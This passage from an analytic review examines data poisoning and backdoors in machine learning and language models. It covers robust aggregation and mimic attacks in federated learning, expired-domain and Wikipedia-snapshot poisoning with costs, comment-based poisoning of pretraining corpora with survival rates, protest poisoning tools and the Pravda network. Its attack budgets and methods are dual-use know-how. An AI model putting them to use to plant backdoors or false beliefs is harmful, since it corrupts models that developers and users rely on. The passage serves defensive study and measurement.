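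An attacker can make this worse by copying one honest participant's updates, which gives that participant's data too much influence. In a test of this mimic attack, five of 25 participants were attackers. When participants held different data, accuracy was 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum, compared with 92.7% for plain averaging. The server cannot tell a copy from the original by its content. It could look for duplicates, but attackers might avoid detection by adding a little noise.

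As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, which sorts the updates into small random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. These averages differ less from one another than the original updates do, but one bad update can corrupt its group's average. If four of 20 participants are malicious and the groups have two members, as many as four of the ten averages can be bad, which raises the bad share from 20% to as much as 40%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that bucketing isn't guaranteed to reduce the differences in every round, and that attackers can do the most damage in the rounds where it fails.

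Discarding outliers also raises an ethical problem. In their 2022 paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that where there is no clear ground truth, as in deciding which words are abusive, it may mean discarding the views of minorities. A central trainer that filters unusual text faces the same problem, but it can at least read the text before removing it.

### When robust aggregation helps against poisoned data

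Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) prove that a version of the trimmed mean, combined with momentum (a running average of each participant's past gradients), reduces the error to the order of δζ²/μ even against Byzantine participants. This matches the lower bound for data poisoning up to constant factors, so if participants can only poison their data, a rule designed for that case could reduce the error further by at most a constant factor.

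The result holds only if clearly fewer than half of the participants are bad and the loss meets certain smoothness and steepness conditions. It covers only attacks on overall performance, so it offers little protection against backdoors.

The paper also compares poison concentrated in a few participants' data with poison spread across everyone's. If f of n participants have entirely corruptible data, and b of the m examples held by each of the others are corruptible, the unavoidable error is of the order of

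(f/n) · ζ²/μ + (b/m) · σ²/μ

where σ² limits the variation among one participant's own examples. Central training is the case with a single participant, so only the second term remains. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that concentrated poison is more harmful because participants' data often differ a lot. But that is true only if ζ² is larger than σ², and examples on one phone may vary more than the averages of different phones.

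Pooling the data doesn't lower this floor either. The variation among pooled examples includes the differences between suppliers, so it is roughly σ² + ζ². For example, if σ² = 4, ζ² = 1, μ = 1 and 5% of all examples are bad, then ignoring constants, the formula gives 0.05 when the poison is concentrated in a few participants, 0.20 when it is spread evenly among them, and 0.25 when the data are pooled and any example could be poisoned. A central trainer therefore loses useful information if it discards the record of who supplied each example.

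Holding the data centrally does help when the data are sound but the computers are unreliable. Karimireddy and colleagues cite work showing that a server with the whole training set, for example one that uses rented machines or volunteers' computers, can overcome differences between the participants' data. Such a server can give several machines the same examples and compare their results.

### The same attack in both settings

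Few of the experiments described so far compare central and distributed training directly. Mohammed and Saad did so in *Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attack on Centralized and Federated Learning environments*, using the clean-label attack that surrounds a target image in the network's representation. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, first centrally and then in a federation of three participants, one of them malicious.

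On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 9–14% of the time in central training and 3–4% in the federation. On the digits, it succeeded more often in the federation (14%) than in central training (6–15%, averaging about 10%). The central CIFAR-10 figures come from the study's table, and some differ from those in its text.

The attacker's budgets in the two settings match only in part. Mohammed and Saad used the same numbers of poisoned images in both, 25 or 125 for CIFAR-10 and 25 for the digits, but do not explain how they divided the clean images among the three participants. If the malicious participant held a third of 2,500 images, 25 poisoned ones would be about 3% of its data and 1% of the total. If it held only poisoned images, its whole update would come from them. These attacks are very different, and the server might also weight the participants differently.

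The differences are also small. If each success rate comes from 100 test images, as one passage suggests, the gap between 10% and 14% on the digits could easily be chance. The CIFAR-10 gap is larger, but the attack was meant to make the network classify trucks as cars, which a network with 88.7% accuracy will sometimes do anyway. Without a success rate for an unpoisoned network, the 3–4% in the federation might not reflect the attack at all. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that either setting resists poisoning better, or that the more resistant setting depends on the data set.

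Bouaziz and colleagues matched the attackers' budgets much more carefully, but they compared two kinds of corruption, not central and distributed training. A better test of the two settings would keep the clean examples, the poisoned examples and the total amount of training fixed, while varying how many participants hold the poisoned examples and whether the server averages their updates or uses a robust rule. With plain averaging and one full gradient per round, central and distributed training should give identical results, which would be a useful check on the experiment.

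### One trainer as a single point of failure

The proofs above assume an honest server or trainer, so they do not cover tampering inside the training pipeline, a danger that grows with central control. An employee who can add examples after the filters have run, or an outsider who takes over that part of the pipeline, does not need to disguise them. Someone with access to the training code could also tamper with the random numbers to plant cryptographic backdoors, which poisoned examples alone could not do. Even the voting defence that certifies predictions against hundreds of changes to the data assumes that nobody has altered the program that counts the votes.

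Federated learning only partly removes the risk of an attack by the central operator. The server does not hold the data, but it combines the updates and sends out the result, so whoever controls it could replace the model in a single round. Training without a server removes this central point of control, but in the experiment with 16 members, one attacker's backdoor still spread to its neighbours. Distributed training therefore adds participants who might attack, and it does not always remove the central operator, who could also do so.

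Outsiders have to trust a central trainer because they usually see neither the data nor the training. Making the finished parameters easier to read would only partly solve this problem, because it comes from secrecy rather than illegibility. A trainer could publish a hash of its data set before training and let an independent auditor repeat some of the steps with the same data, code and random numbers. If the parameters came out different, the auditor would know that something had changed, without having to understand the parameters. A matching result would show only that the trainer had used the data it committed to, and an insider could have poisoned those data before anyone computed the hash. Auditing a federation in this way would be much harder, because the data stay with the participants, who may since have deleted them or left.

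## Observations of live data sources and deployed systems

Nearly every experiment described so far began with the poison already in the training data or the attacker already taking part in training. A real outsider first has to get the poison into the training data. Researchers have measured live websites, questioned deployed chatbots and surveyed companies to find out whether that is possible and whether anyone has done it. These researchers can't control who attacks or know for certain which data are bad, so their findings are harder to interpret than experimental results.

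### Expired domains and timed edits

Many large image collections are only lists of links and captions, so anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list can change the images that later users download from it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each collection whose expired domains they priced. For LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, 0.01% is about 41,000 images.

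Poisoning a very small share of a dataset can be enough to change a model's behavior. Researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In another test, it made a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time. These attacks assumed a budget of $1,000 rather than $60, because the attacker can't change the captions and has to buy domains whose captions suit the attack.

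The researchers also bought six expired domains from each of ten collections and logged the requests without returning any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They then checked whether someone had already done this by looking for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. In a collection of 3.3 million images, one domain met both conditions, but it belonged to a speculator whose server answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, at least 175 million pictures had changed since the collection's release, so they checked only a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. They mostly compared pictures by overall similarity, which would reveal crude replacements more easily than the faint alterations that clean-label attacks use.

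Developers usually train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which the site takes on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently, even if a volunteer reverts the edit on the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They expect account bans and editing limits would keep a real attacker well below these levels. Wikipedia also publishes the time of every edit, so developers could remove text that editors deleted soon after the snapshot.

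The maintainers of six image collections responded by publishing hashes of the pictures, and the researchers added an option to the most popular download program to check pictures against them. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the smaller collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million pictures, most of them presumably harmless. Three large collections that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the procedure.

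Both weaknesses involve data that nobody has reviewed. The image collections are too large for anyone to check every picture, and even if someone did, a later user might download different ones. Volunteers review Wikipedia's articles, but a snapshot can include edits they have not yet checked.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a published training corpus. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of ordinary web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an outsider could reach this larger body of text by posting comments on other people's websites. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a comment aimed at a random crawled page ends up in the training data:

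P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first factor, they looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release. For the other two, they replaced real comments in downloaded copies of pages with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the copies through the software used to build Dolma 3. The table applies the rates they found to a million crawled pages.

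| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The overall chance is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. The filters remove most pages, but they evaluate each page as a whole and mostly don't distinguish between parts written by different people. Pages with the planted comments passed all the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments. Repeatedly rewriting the comments to get past the filters did not significantly increase how often they survived.

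Graf and colleagues combine their estimate with the 250 documents that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or post about 6,300 comments if they chose only pages that accept comments. But Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, many of them gibberish, while a 37.5-word comment has roughly 50 tokens of fluent English. The survival rate of such comments therefore can't readily be combined with the number of documents needed in those experiments.

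Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues did this, gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, the trigger of a jailbreak backdoor in 6.7%, and claims that one brand is better than another in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore removes most poison of the kind that worked with 250 documents, but leaves most ordinary false statements in place.

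Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included comments favouring one company over its rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model preferred the favoured company, with 50% meaning no preference. For the largest model, the score was 52.5% without poison, 63.7% when the comments made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and 71.5% at 0.1%.

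Most of this effect disappeared after supervised fine-tuning on clean data. The largest model then scored 53.6% and 54.0% at those two levels, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. The remaining gap is smaller than the spread among clean models of different sizes. Zhang and colleagues found that similar comparisons did affect finished assistants of up to 7 billion parameters, so the outcome may depend on how a developer fine-tunes.

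Even the smallest dose, 0.001% of the training data, was large for a comment campaign. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that dose equals roughly 10,000 short comments. At the measured survival rates, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments on pages that accept them to get that many into the training data.

A real campaign would probably need even more. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites, so their estimate leaves out the spam filters and moderators that would delete many comments in practice. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment sections, at most 23% let people post without an account. The estimate also covers only one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter or looser ones.

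Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, failed as a way to get text into the crawl data. The researchers found more than a million advertising slots in the data but no text advertisements, because the slots stay empty until a browser runs the page's scripts. Technical details unrelated to security can thus affect what reaches a model.

### A chatbot that learned from its users

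Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users led it to post offensive messages. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, describes this as data poisoning by a coordinated group that exploited a feedback loop. Users could shape Tay's later behaviour through what they said to it. Repeating a user's words on request involves no learning, so Tay is an example of poisoning only to the extent that what it learned from some users affected its messages to others.

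In this case, anyone could see the result on Twitter almost immediately, so neither illegibility nor secrecy was involved. The system lacked a check on what users were teaching it, which makes this a case of unseen data. The case is a poor guide to attacks on pretraining, in which an attacker may plant a text long before the release of a model that learned from it.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly to protest against companies that train on their work without permission. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) compares them to workers who sabotaged machinery in labour disputes. Artists use a tool called Nightshade. According to TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from*, it alters an image so that AI systems have trouble learning from it, but people see almost no difference. As in a clean-label attack, the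 picture still matches its description. TechRadar reports no measured effect on a commercial image generator, and cautions that companies filter their data long before training.

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, supplies corrupted text and code that website owners can serve to AI companies' crawlers. Futurism, citing The Register's source, reports that the people behind it work for major US AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined 306 threads on the campaign's Reddit forum and found claims that the poison works in 39.5% of them and scepticism in 16.3%. These figures reflect supporters' beliefs and don't measure the poison's effect on any model. Across all the communities in the study, only 4.6% of actions against AI involved data poisoning.

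There are reasons to doubt that Poison Fountain will have much effect. It generates new material for every request, which would defeat a search for exact duplicates, but a developer who keeps a record of sources could drop a participating website. The campaign also aims to make models worse in general, so its faulty code has to compete with a huge amount of working code, much as Alber and colleagues' false medical articles competed with accurate ones. Any noticeable damage would probably show up in the developer's ordinary tests before release.

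Companies don't publish which pages they trained their models on, so outsiders, including the protesters themselves, can't settle the matter.

A group can also make an AI product give false answers without affecting any model's training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on pages retrieved when someone asks a question, so the false claim could appear as soon as the search engine found a page containing it and disappear once the engine stopped showing that page.

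### The Pravda network and live search

The Pravda network, which the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024, is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual European model, cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own stories, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder reports that one of the sites has fewer than 1,000 daily visitors. Several research groups have concluded that the network targets AI systems rather than people, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". Low traffic fits that explanation, but it would also fit a propaganda site that had failed to attract readers.

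In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated these stories in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute both NewsGuard's figure and the explanation for it. They object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and confused repeating a claim with flagging it as false. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim. UTS (2025) describes an informal retest of NewsGuard's prompts in which no Pravda sites appeared.

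Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions about details that only Pravda sites had covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources are scarce, rather than to successful grooming. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared for all kinds of prompts.

That argument is weaker than the measurements. Poisoned training data should also have most effect on obscure subjects, as with the rare words in the spam filter, so both explanations predict that the problem will concentrate on niche topics. Both could also be true, because a propagandist can fill a data void on purpose. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, mentions earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be trying to do this. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't rule this out, but note that the network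 copies stories indiscriminately, which doesn't look like a search for gaps.

Neither test shows an effect on training. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page most likely found it by searching the web while composing its answer. Some of the stories in NewsGuard's test circulated as late as February 2025, probably too late to be in the training data of chatbots tested the following month. If live search is the cause, the company can block the sites without retraining its model.

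### The Pravda network and training data

To look for effects on training, DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). It found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. This is a tiny share of the roughly 2 billion items in a single monthly release, but it might still be enough to matter. Alber and colleagues measured an effect from about 2,000 false medical articles, though in a much smaller training set.

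Text archived by Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in a model's training data. DFRLab tested for this using Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with public parameters and no post-training, by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it continued word for word. The model reproduced nearly all of a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT that made false claims about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model also reproduced a press release by a Chinese state broadcaster.

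The test failed for text from Doppelgänger, another Russian influence campaign, even though the archive held almost 10,000 pages from one of its sites. DFRLab infers that Meta's filters may have removed these pages. But a model can learn from a page without memorising it, so the failed test doesn't rule out that the pages influenced the model. Many sites in a Chinese network could not have influenced a model through the archive, because their pages load text by script and the crawler saved them without that text.

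DFRLab did not test Pravda's own articles, because Llama's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of them, and DFRLab knew of no more recent model that was large and open enough. Its statement that propaganda has "already" compromised training data rests on the archive and on the RT article. RT may well have written that article for human readers, in which case it is propaganda that a developer collected by accident rather than a deliberate attempt to poison a model. A model that completes an article from its first sentence also won't necessarily endorse the article's claim when asked about it.

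At least one developer, the *TildeOpen LLM* team, took the precaution of excluding the Pravda domains and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data, and believes it was the first to do so. The team knew where each page came from, so it could filter by source without having to identify propaganda by its content.

Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* argues that people can detect grooming only from a chatbot's answers, because companies reveal so little about their data. DFRLab's work shows that this is too pessimistic when the archive and the model are public. Secrecy is the main obstacle for closed models. Llama's parameters are public but hard to interpret, so DFRLab still had to infer from the model's output what it had learned.

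### What practitioners report

Surveys of companies might reveal attacks that never became public. Cinà and colleagues write that industry acknowledges poisoning as a relevant threat, though this doesn't show that any company has been attacked. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* cites a 2020 finding by Kumar and colleagues that practitioners were not equipped to prevent, detect or respond to attacks on their machine learning systems.

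*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey by Grosse and colleagues, provides what they call the first estimate of real incidents that the media had not covered. It concludes that security incidents involving machine learning are less common than ordinary ones. Since the machine learning incidents include evasion and other attacks on finished models, poisoning must be rarer still among the incidents companies know about. The survey also predates the current generation of language models. If Kumar and colleagues were right that companies lacked the means to detect attacks, their employees could have reported few incidents because they missed many.

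Newer figures are hard to find. *Data poisoning*, a page by the security company Vectra AI, states that none of the analyst reports or surveys the company checked gives a rate for poisoning. Vectra AI sells security products, so it would have good reason to quote such a figure if one existed.

### What silence can mean

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale data set. Since then, there seems to have been no confirmed case of someone changing a commercial model's behaviour by planting material in its public training data. The RT article comes closest, but there is no evidence of intent.

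Perhaps few people have tried to poison training data. The attacker has to guess what a developer will collect, get past filters designed for other purposes, and wait for a new model, whose later training may erase the effect. Planting a false story for a model to find through live search is quicker, and anyone can check whether it worked.

Undetected attacks are also plausible, but how plausible depends on the type of poison. Suppose, for illustration, that developers notice one backdoor in ten and disclose one in five of those they notice. Each attack then has a 2% chance of becoming public, and there is a 13% chance that none of 100 successful attacks would. If the poison instead damaged models so visibly that developers noticed nine attacks in ten, and they disclosed the same share, the chance that none of 20 attacks became public would be only 2%. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore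 fairly good evidence against widespread, obvious sabotage but poor evidence against backdoors.

Whether a successful poisoning attack is disclosed depends on who would benefit. Protesters want publicity and would announce a success if they could prove it. A criminal or an intelligence service would keep quiet. A company that discovered its own model had been poisoned might also keep quiet, since admitting it would alarm customers, and then only the company's secrecy would keep the public from knowing.

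The absence of cases may partly reflect delay. Text planted in 2025 can't affect a model trained in 2023, and outsiders can't properly test for memorised text until someone releases a large base model trained on newer data.
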